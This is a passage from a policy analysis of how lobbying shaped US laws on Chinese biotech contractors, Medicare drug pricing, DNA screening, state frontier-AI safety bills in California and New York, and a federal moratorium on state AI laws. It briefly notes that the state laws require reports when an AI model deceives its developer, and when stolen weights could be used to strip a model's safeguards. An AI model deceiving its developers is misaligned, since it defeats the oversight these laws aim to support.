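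WuXi responded by hiring lobbyists who included a former chief of staff to a Democratic senator and a former deputy chief of staff to a Republican House speaker, according to Endpoints News' *WuXi builds out lobbying bench amid legislative effort to blacklist company*. Axios (2024) reported that the company spent $210,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2024, more than double the first quarter's total. FLCube's *WuXi AppTec Spends Over USD 360,000 on US Lobbying*, which relays an Endpoints report, gives at least $360,000. Even the higher figure, which may include more of the outside firms' filings, is only about 0.05% of WuXi's US revenue for the quarter.

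The lobbyists' contacts got WuXi few chances to make its case. Some Republican lawmakers barred their staff from meeting Chinese companies or their lobbyists, according to BioCentury's *How WuXi AppTec is battling the Biosecure Act*. A WuXi executive said that some members of Congress "don't take our calls" and that those who listened had not responded to the company's information. In Hall and Deardorff's account, lobbyists need allies they can help, but few members wanted to be known as WuXi's ally.

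### BIO changes sides

WuXi's American customers had better access. WuXi belonged to their trade association, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), which at first lobbied on WuXi's side, according to Representative Mike Gallagher, a sponsor of the bill. On March 5, 2024, Gallagher asked the Justice Department to investigate whether BIO was acting as an unregistered foreign agent. WuXi then quit the association, BioWorld reported. BIO announced the split, according to BioSpace's *WuXi AppTec Shared Client IP with Beijing, Say US Intelligence Officials*.

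BIO also endorsed the bill that month. The threat of an investigation probably hastened the decision, though BIO's newly appointed chief executive may have wanted a different policy anyway. Either way, the episode shows a limit on what a company can get from a trade association, because BIO's other members had little reason to risk their own standing in Congress for one Chinese contractor.

Biotech companies had reason to ask for time. BIO surveyed 124 companies that spring and found that 79% had at least one contract with a Chinese manufacturer. Companies said that switching could take up to eight years. In May the bill's sponsors added a clause that let existing contracts continue until 2032, according to BioSpace's *WuXi Biologics Takes Net Profit Hit*. That gave companies about the eight years they had said they might need, which is fairly good evidence that the industry influenced the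 text.

### Failure in 2024, passage in 2025

The bill had few open opponents in Congress. A Senate committee approved its version 11 to 1, and the House passed the bill 306 to 81 in September 2024. The full Senate never voted on it. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defense authorization, a must-pass bill, but the House Rules Committee left it out in June. WuXi's shares rose on the news, according to pharmaphorum's *WuXi buoyed as BIOSECURE Act is left out of US spending bill*. The final defense bill that December omitted it too.

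The delay was valuable to WuXi. Pharma Manufacturing's *China's WuXi AppTec reports record revenue in Q4, barely mentions BIOSECURE Act* (2025) reported that the company's revenue and profit reached record highs in the last quarter of 2024. Lobbying may have contributed to the delay, but Congress leaves many popular bills unfinished, and nobody has shown that WuXi's spending kept the BIOSECURE Act out of the defense bill.

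A revised BIOSECURE Act became law a year later as a section of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization. The House passed the whole authorization 312 to 112, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), and President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025. The table compares the law with the 2024 House bill, using descriptions of the texts from Weil's *Proposed BIOSECURE Act Targets Chinese Biotech Firms* (2024) and Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025).

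| | House bill, 2024 | Law, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies named | WuXi AppTec, WuXi Biologics, BGI, MGI, Complete Genomics | None |
| How the ban reaches a company | The bill names it, or the government adds it later | The White House budget office lists it, based on a Pentagon list or on criteria in the law |
| Existing contracts | May continue until 2032 | May continue for five years after the government revises its procurement rules |

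The five-year period could last longer than the old one. The budget office has until December 18, 2026, to publish its list and then 180 days to issue guidance, after which officials have a year to revise the procurement rules. If they use all that time, existing contracts will be protected until about mid-2033.

### Who gained from the new text

Drug companies gained an obscure protection for their Medicaid and Medicare sales. Medicaid and Medicare Part B, which covers drugs that doctors administer, pay for a company's products only if it also offers them to federal buyers under a contract with the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under earlier drafts of the law, a company that used a banned supplier might have lost that contract and, as a result, its much larger Medicaid and Medicare sales. The law treats such a company as meeting the contract requirement if it offered to sign and only the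 BIOSECURE ban prevented the contract. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the clause as a response to concerns about the earlier drafts.

WuXi gained a chance to defend itself. Mondaq's *BIOSECURE Included in Draft National Defense Authorization Act of 2026* notes that the first version of the BIOSECURE Act gave the companies it named no comparable way to contest their status. Gonzalez (2026), in *WuXi AppTec's 1260H Listing Brings the BIOSECURE Act Back to Center Stage*, writes that naming them had been a major cause of industry opposition and calls the change a limited win for the industry.

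In June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi to its list of "Chinese military companies," which put the company on course for a ban. WuXi sued, and on August 7 Judge James Boasberg blocked the listing, finding that all three of the Pentagon's reasons were factually deficient (Ropes & Gray, 2026). WuXi could not have made the same argument against the 2024 bill, because the legal rule it relied on, which forbids arbitrary decisions, applies to agencies, not Congress.

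Meetings with officials had done less for WuXi AppTec. In its complaint against the Pentagon, the company (2026) says it met officials in November 2025 to argue against being listed, and later learned that the deputy secretary had told Congress weeks earlier that he intended to list it. The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026). The Pentagon can list the company again with better evidence, and the budget office could also ban it under the law's separate criteria.

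The Chinese gene-sequencing companies gained much less. BGI and MGI were already on the Pentagon's list when the law passed, and the Pentagon added Complete Genomics in June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update*. ABC News' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (2026) reported that the administration also banned imports from BGI and its affiliates in October over alleged forced labor. One explanation is that American drug companies depended more on WuXi than on BGI, so WuXi benefited from their lobbying. But the government may also have had stronger evidence against BGI.

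Contractors outside China also stand to gain. L.E.K. Consulting (2024) expected the bill to push drug companies toward them. The threat of a law could lead some companies to switch before any ban takes effect, which is another reason not to judge the act only by its grace periods.

### The rare-disease exemption

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some of its most expensive drugs. The drug industry lobbied hard against the law, lost, and has since tried to narrow it.

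The 2022 law exempted a drug from negotiation if the government had designated it for only one rare disease, defined as one affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. A company could lose the exemption by developing the drug for a second rare disease. The industry and some patient groups argued that this discouraged useful research. In July 2025 Congress extended the exemption to drugs for several rare diseases, as long as they treat no common diseases. The change began as a separate bill, the ORPHAN Cures Act, and passed as part of the budget law that Republicans called the One Big Beautiful Bill.

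A less obvious part of the clause delays negotiation for some drugs. Medicare cannot select a drug for negotiation until at least seven years after approval, or 11 years for biologics, which are made from living cells. For a drug first approved only for rare diseases, that period now starts when it is approved for a common one. The change gave two of the best-selling cancer drugs, Keytruda and Opdivo, an extra year before a negotiated price could apply. Another, Darzalex, became exempt because it treats only rare diseases.

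When legislators voted on the clause, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected it to cost the government $4.9 billion over ten years. In October 2025, three months after the law passed, the office raised its estimate to $8.8 billion. Drug companies know their own products' approval histories in detail, so they were probably better placed than most legislators to see what the clause was worth.

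The industry's main trade association, PhRMA, reported spending about $13 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, as Republicans were planning the budget bill. OpenSecrets puts lobbying by the whole drug and health products industry at well over $350 million a year. Both figures also cover lobbying on tariffs, patents and many other issues.

Even so, Kang's break-even arithmetic is useful here. If PhRMA had spent its entire $13 million on the exemption, and the $8.8 billion cost to the government were all extra revenue for drug companies, the spending would have paid for itself by raising the clause's chance of passing by 0.15 percentage points. In reality, some of the cost is not company revenue and only some companies benefit, but the gap between the two sums is so large that these details hardly affect whether lobbying was worthwhile.

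### Why a small clause is a good target

The industry did not get the larger change it wanted, which was to make Medicare wait 13 years after approval before negotiated prices can take effect for pills, as it does for biologics. The wait for most pills is nine years, a difference companies call the "pill penalty". Trump endorsed fixing it in an April 2025 executive order, but the budget law did not change it. The law also left out a longer delay for certain drugs that target genes. Extending the period for pills would have affected far more of the program, since seven of the first ten drugs Medicare chose for negotiation were pills or similar drugs.

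The rare-disease clause was easier to accept. Its original estimated cost was about 0.14% of the $3.4 trillion that the budget law was expected to add to deficits. Even the later estimate comes to about $13 a year for each of the roughly 68 million people on Medicare. A drug company could gain hundreds of millions of dollars from the clause, while no individual patient or taxpayer had much reason to fight it. Supporters could also present it, with some justification, as help for people with rare diseases.

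The size of the bill also helped the clause pass. Voters care a lot about drug prices, but the public argument in mid-2025 was mainly about tax cuts and Medicaid, so the clause got little attention. The Senate Finance Committee left it out of its first draft, but Republican leaders restored it before the final vote. The leaders used the reconciliation procedure, so opponents couldn't filibuster the bill. A senator who disliked only this clause had to get it removed or vote against the entire bill, which passed the Senate 51 to 50.

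This evidence doesn't prove that lobbying won the exemption, because the ORPHAN Cures Act also had supporters in both parties and a reasonable argument about research incentives. Still, the exemption fits the subsidy account well, since a friendly office needs much less time to use a few lines of text from a lobbyist than to defend a costly change in public.

### Screening DNA orders

Researchers order synthetic DNA online, and some make it in their own labs with benchtop machines. Suppliers can screen orders before making or shipping the DNA, which means verifying the customer and checking for sequences linked to dangerous viruses, bacteria or toxins. Large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to set voluntary safeguards, and the federal government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

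Under the Biden administration's 2024 framework, scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy from suppliers that screened orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers were to check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) from April 2025, and sequences of at least 50 from October 2026.

On May 5, 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 DNA screening framework within 90 days and to strengthen enforcement. They finished on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. The new policy requires grant recipients to buy only from certified suppliers, which must use screening software that NIST, a federal standards agency, has verified. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers the new policy a clear improvement on the 2024 framework, which relied more on suppliers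 to vouch for themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that violators can lose their funding and be barred from new federal money for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, a year after the older framework would have required screening of the same short sequences. It still does not cover privately funded labs, which do an estimated 25% of the country's research on human pathogens. A future president can change the policy without Congress.

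### Companies that want to be regulated

In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make screening mandatory for all suppliers selling to US customers. Three large companies that make or use synthetic DNA, Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, endorsed it, according to Cotton's office.

These companies have a commercial reason to support the bill. Many large suppliers already pay to screen orders, while some competitors save money by not screening. A mandate would remove that advantage and add little cost for companies that already screen, much as the GENIUS Act suited stablecoin issuers that already held safe reserves. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) supports mandatory screening but warns that the rules could entrench big suppliers, which can afford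 compliance more easily than small ones.

Biosecurity groups want much the same thing for different reasons. In June 2026, 69 people, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping for DNA orders, according to NSCEB (2026), a congressional commission on biotechnology. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organized the letter. The letter, printed in full in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), acknowledged that the evidence on whether AI had already increased biological risk was "genuinely mixed," but argued that screening was worthwhile regardless and asked Congress to act that session.

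### Why agreement has not produced a law

There is more agreement on the goal than on how to reach it. In July 2026 the House passed a different bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, under a fast procedure meant for measures with wide support. It would have NIST develop screening standards but would not require suppliers to use them. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation." The bill probably passed easily because it avoided the question of whether to make the standards mandatory.

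Mandatory screening also has to go through different committees. A House bill on DNA synthesis security, introduced on August 31, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. The Science Committee had handled the voluntary standards. Mehta and Hopkins name disputes over committee jurisdiction, budget cuts and gridlock as reasons that even bipartisan bills stall. They count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, up from three between 2006 and 2018. That count includes letters, reports and stalled bills, so it measures attention better than progress.

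Nobody loses much from the delay in mandating DNA screening, either. Drug companies, by contrast, could put a dollar value on each year without negotiated prices and had lobbyists to keep pressing for it. The main benefit of DNA screening is a lower chance of disaster, which is spread across the whole population and which voters would never notice. Suppliers that already screen would like a mandate but can do business without one. Signing an open letter also takes much less work than spending months helping congressional staff reconcile two bills, and AI companies have other bills that affect them more directly. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes screening policy as a series of reactions to events, and no recent event has forced Congress to act.

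Some opposition may not be visible yet, because federal lobbying reports don't record positions and smaller suppliers may object once officials write detailed rules. Legislators also had a sensible reason to wait for the administration's revised policy. It now gives them a model to build on, but it may make a law seem less urgent.

The Cotton bill has not been unusually slow. It is only ten months old, and BIOSECURE needed nearly two years and two defense bills, even with the rivalry with China behind it. Even without strong opponents, though, a bill needs someone to find it floor time or a place in a larger package. The two mandatory bills will expire on January 3, 2027, and NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

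## State AI safety bills in California and New York

Between 2024 and 2026, California and New York considered three bills meant to keep advanced AI from causing a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a much weaker one, SB 53, a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after its sponsors agreed to replace most of its text with language from SB 53. Both laws lost provisions that companies had opposed, so industry influence is easier to see in the changes between drafts than in the final votes.

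### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

All three bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 1047, by the San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that also cost over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and an outside auditor, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offense, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill.

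Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, Pluribus News reported. In all, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press.

State filings don't show what companies spent on this bill. Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, its highest quarterly total in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). But much of that money went to fighting bills that would have made technology platforms pay for news. CalMatters (2024) reported that Amazon spent over $918,000 that quarter, triple its total a year earlier. Amazon also had a stake in the news bills. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that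 spring, according to KQED.

Wiener weakened the bill to win over its critics. In August 2024 legislators amended it along lines that Anthropic had suggested, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. The amendments dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a model had done harm. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs." Google, OpenAI and Meta still opposed it.

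The Senate passed an early version of the bill 32 to 1, according to the website California Compute, and the Assembly passed the amended bill in August. But California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than 40 years, so whether the bill became law depended on Newsom.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

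Governor Newsom's objection to strict standards fits his veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 a year later better than his objection to size thresholds does. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserves its main duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, so it also misses any danger from small models. But it mostly requires companies to describe what they do about safety and then keep to it, which is less strict than what SB 1047 required.

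### How SB 53 became acceptable

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation of models. Wiener rewrote SB 53, which he had introduced that year, to follow the report.

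The Assembly committee's analysis lists nine organizations that opposed the new bill, SB 53, or wanted it amended, compared with 165 for SB 1047. The drop is smaller than it looks, because several of the nine are trade associations that represent many companies. The committee also warned that some groups might not have updated their positions since the latest amendments. But the supporters had also changed, and now included a large AI developer.

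KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53. In its letter of support, Anthropic said the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed, and would stop competitors from cutting back on safety to save money. Stablecoin issuers with safe reserves and DNA suppliers that already screened orders had similar reasons to accept regulation. OpenAI told Governor Newsom that companies following federal or international rules should count as complying with California's. Google took no public position, and Meta started a super PAC to resist regulation.

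Legislators made the deepest cuts in the last weeks of the session, after the experts had reported. In late August and on September 5, they removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the incidents that companies must report. They also took away the attorney general's power to update which companies the law covers. The state's technology department can now only recommend such changes to the legislature.

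The experts' advice can't explain these cuts. The group had stressed independent evaluation, which the audits would have provided, and wanted whistleblower protection to extend to contractors, whom the September text left out. It had also warned against using a company's size to decide who is covered, yet legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

Companies probably had more to do with the changes. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. He said Anthropic gave technical assistance and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group. The best evidence that companies influenced a particular provision comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill. He told the same outlet that companies had pressed Wiener's team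 about the harm whistleblowers could do them, and that his group took their concerns about trade secrets seriously. The final text protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents.

Wiener's office would not say who asked for which edit, and the legislature withheld its correspondence with him, so it is unclear how many of the cuts came from lobbyists and how many from the governor, who had already vetoed one bill.

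The trade groups did not get everything they wanted. After the September amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and a third association still asked for 60 days to fix violations before any penalty, and for no special whistleblower rules. They also objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that a small company could build a dangerous model. One late change made the law stricter by covering risks to more than 50 people, instead of the 100 in the earlier draft.

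The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 to 7, and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as building public trust while letting innovation continue.

### The RAISE Act before and after Hochul

New York's bill, by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, also lost provisions before it reached the governor. The Senate's March 2025 draft required yearly outside audits, protected whistleblowers and set penalties at 5% of a developer's computing costs, or 15% for repeat violations. The text that passed in June had no audit requirement and no section on whistleblowers. It capped penalties at $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, which is lower than the March penalties for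 any developer that had spent over $200 million on computing.

Legislators had given up the audits and whistleblower protections by June 2025. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, describes Governor Hochul's 2026 rewrite as removing them. Her rewrite therefore weakened the bill less than such comparisons suggest.

The June text was still stricter than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also gave state officials access to nearly all of a company's safety plan, including parts the company had removed from the public version.

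Opponents then had six months to lobby the governor. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator backed a campaign for a veto. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year, including lobbying contracts and more than $100,000 of online advertising, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Its Google ads against RAISE appeared more than 6 million times. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York spending on bills like RAISE.

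Both sides raised money for Hochul, who faced re-election in November 2026. Bores co-hosted an October fundraiser that raised nearly $250,000 for her, San Francisco Public Press reported, citing The New York Times. The investor Ron Conway and the head of Tech:NYC, an industry group, helped her raise money in San Francisco. The American Prospect quoted speculation that she had left the bill unsigned for months to collect donations from both sides. Nobody has produced evidence of that, and donations from both sides make it harder to argue that either bought her decision.

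New York's procedure gave Governor Hochul unusual power over the text of the RAISE Act. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators agree to pass changes, called chapter amendments, the following year. A California governor can only sign or veto what the legislature sends, so companies there had to win their changes before the final vote. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto RAISE unless legislators replaced it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

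Her stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Gounardes said that her office insisted on California's approach and that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks. She signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026.

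### What changed in the text

The table compares SB 1047 with early and final versions of the other two bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53, law | RAISE, passed June 2025 | RAISE, law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Developers with revenue over $100 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
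| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | From 2030 | No | No | No |
| Special whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Safety staff only | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

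The change from computing costs to revenue can reduce the duties of companies that spend heavily on AI before they sell anything. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a research company founded by Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to train large models without earning revenue. The June text could have imposed the full set of duties on it, but the amended law requires a company like it only to publish basic facts about each model it releases, report serious incidents and avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk. Even those duties are hard to enforce, because the attorney general can seek penalties only from the larger companies.

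RAISE's sponsors presented the 72-hour deadline as a victory, since Hochul had first proposed California's 15 days. But the amendments also changed what companies must report. A hacker who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could use them to remove its safeguards. The June text required companies to report such a theft if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm. The amended law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, a condition that California's legislators had added to SB 53 in September. Even with the 72-hour deadline, New York will therefore lose most of the early warning that the June text would have provided about these thefts.

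Both laws still require a report when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated slightly when it described the result as documentation after a disaster.

The sponsors won some other points, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires them only to describe their approach. New York also created an AI office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, but California gave no agency comparable power.

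Most of the rest of New York's law was modeled on California's, much as other states had modeled their privacy laws on Virginia's. Lobbying in Sacramento in September therefore helped decide what New York's law would require, although no New York legislator had taken part in the talks there. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment of the two laws as a step toward clearer expectations for companies.

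### What 2026 brought

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. California's emergency services office must publish its first yearly summary of reported incidents by that later date. The summary will combine the reports and omit company names, so it will help show how often developers report incidents but not which developers report them.

Companies can still lobby over both laws. By January 2027, California's technology department must give the legislature its first recommendations on who the law should cover. New York's new office can require more reporting, including submission of the plans that companies now only have to publish, and it will charge the large developers for its costs. Hall and Miler's work on agency oversight suggests that companies will try to influence these rules too, with less press attention than the bills received.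 The White House is also asking Congress to override state AI laws, which could end both the California and New York laws.

Opponents can weaken a law by postponing it, as they did in Colorado. The state's AI law, passed in May 2024, deals mainly with discrimination when companies use AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Technology companies and other businesses lobbied for changes, and legislators tried to agree on them in a special session in August 2025. When the talks failed, legislators moved the start date to June 30, 2026. Companies got almost five more months before they had to comply, and opponents got another regular session to seek a weaker law.

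### Why the results differed

Bill design is the most plausible explanation for these outcomes. Newsom and Wiener were the main figures in both California debates, but the second bill required much less of companies. Hochul then insisted on much the same text that Newsom had signed. Neither governor accepted a ban on releasing dangerous models or a penalty large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

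However, industry pressure helped determine the bills' design, so the two are not competing explanations. The late cuts to SB 53 and the rewrite of RAISE mostly went in the direction companies wanted, and people on the other side of the negotiations described being pressed for some of these changes. This is good evidence that the companies had influence but much weaker evidence that their spending produced it, since Anthropic's technical advice and the companies' importance to California's economy would have carried weight without any advertising. San Francisco Public Press put Anthropic's spending on SB 53 lobbying at only $200,000.

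Parts of the industry also failed to get what they most wanted. Venture capitalists lobbied for a veto of RAISE and got a weaker law. Trade groups opposed SB 53 until the end, and Newsom signed it anyway. Spending may have been enough to help change a bill's terms but not to block it once a governor wanted to sign something.

Both governors had political reasons to want a law. Newsom called SB 53 "a template for the nation" in his January 2026 State of the State address, and Hochul contrasted her concern about AI with the federal government's. But Newsom presumably also had national ambitions in 2024, when he vetoed the earlier bill. Ambition therefore can't explain his change of mind unless something else also changed, such as Trump's return to office or a bill that companies found easier to accept.

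Public opinion has a similar weakness. Polling found that 84% of New Yorkers supported RAISE, and 73 of the 79 letters legislators received were in favor. This support probably made a veto unattractive, but it gave Hochul little reason to keep the stricter text. Few voters would have known the difference between a "safety incident" and a "critical safety incident," and she could claim credit for an AI safety law either way.

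In July 2025 the Senate removed a ban on state AI laws from the federal budget bill. The ban could have stopped both states from enforcing their laws. Its removal left room for Newsom to sign SB 53 and gave companies more reason to seek matching state rules in place of a national standard. It can't explain why New York's legislature passed RAISE in June or why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, since both happened before the Senate acted.

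California will soon offer a better comparison, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027. If legislators then pass a bill that restores audits or the ban on risky releases, and the same companies oppose it, the new governor's decision will help show how much depended on Newsom. Gounardes has said he will try again in New York.

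## The fight in Congress over state AI laws and chip exports

Companies that dislike state AI laws, such as the safety laws in California and New York, can ask Congress to override them. Congress refused twice in 2025, although the White House and some of the country's richest companies supported an override. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, which gave the industry part of what it wanted. Nvidia also did better with the president than with Congress. Trump let it sell AI chips to China despite opposition from members of both parties, and by December 2026 Congress was close to passing limits on such sales.

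### A ten-year ban in the budget bill

In May 2025 the House voted to bar states for ten years from enforcing nearly all laws aimed at AI. The ban was a short passage in Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill, which passed by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later admitted she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it. The idea had come about a year earlier from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

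The ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws, most of which the ban would have suspended. The law firm Goodwin (2025) said the ban would also have halted more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures.

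Republicans were using the reconciliation procedure, so opponents could not filibuster. But everything in a reconciliation bill has to affect the federal budget, and a ban on state laws doesn't. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on broadband grants. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

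This got the ban past the Senate's rules but created new opponents. Advocacy groups warned that the wording put the whole $42 billion broadband program at risk for states that regulated AI, as Axios (2025) reported, so even a senator with no opinion on AI might worry about rural internet service.

### How the opposition formed

Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the ban, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. In their letter, the governors praised the rest of Trump's bill and objected to "one small portion" of it, which gave Republican senators a way to oppose the ban without seeming to oppose the president. The attorneys general could explain which laws the ban would stop them from enforcing. Two of them, from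 Washington and Tennessee, joined Cantwell and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn at a public event in June.

Child-safety groups made much of the detailed case against the ban. More than 100 organizations signed a letter led by Encode, Fairplay, Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance. The signers included the NAACP and the Minnesota Family Council, which rarely campaign together. The groups argued that the ban would block rules on sexualized AI companions, and that federal officials could use the new conditions to take back broadband money already promised to states. Encode, which had also co-sponsored California's AI safety bills, works mainly on AI, but many of the other signers do not.

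Musicians mattered in the fight because of Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect artists from AI imitations of their voices, and a federal ban on state AI laws might have made it unenforceable.

Conservative activists appealed to both voters and the president. Mike Davis attacked the ban as an "AI amnesty" on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators. He told AP that he had also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral, while the White House AI adviser David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz pressed for the ban. Axios reported that Trump never took a specific public position on it. If he had demanded the ban, Republican senators would have found it much harder to vote against.

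The AI industry was divided too. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ban in a newspaper essay, saying ten years was far too long for such a fast-moving technology.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In late June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws that protect children or artists. But the exemptions would not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Advocacy groups said companies could use that phrase to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to save. She withdrew from the deal on June 30, saying it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," according to *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025).

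Blackburn then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban entirely. The Senate agreed by 99 to 1 early on July 1, during a session of votes on amendments that lasted 27 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep the ban.

The margin understates senators' support for the ban, since even Cruz voted to remove it. With all 47 Democrats opposed, four Republicans were enough to defeat it, and Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine were already among the amendment's sponsors, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Once two more seemed likely to join them, the ban's supporters had little to gain from voting for it on the record.

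The failure of the ban on state AI laws is still a clear case of well-funded companies losing. The rare-disease exemption from Medicare price negotiation was in the same bill and also had rich supporters, but few people noticed it and it became law. The AI ban drew the attention of governors, parents' groups and conservative media. The two clauses also differed in other ways, since the exemption gave drug companies federal money, while the ban would have taken power from state officials who had allies in the Senate.

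We also can't tell from the vote which group of opponents mattered most. Blackburn heard from all of them within a few weeks, and she had her own reasons to side with Tennessee's musicians, since she announced a run for governor that August. The child-safety groups' contribution is the easiest to trace, because she left the deal soon after they raised their concern about the loophole and gave much the same reason.

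### The defense bill and the executive order

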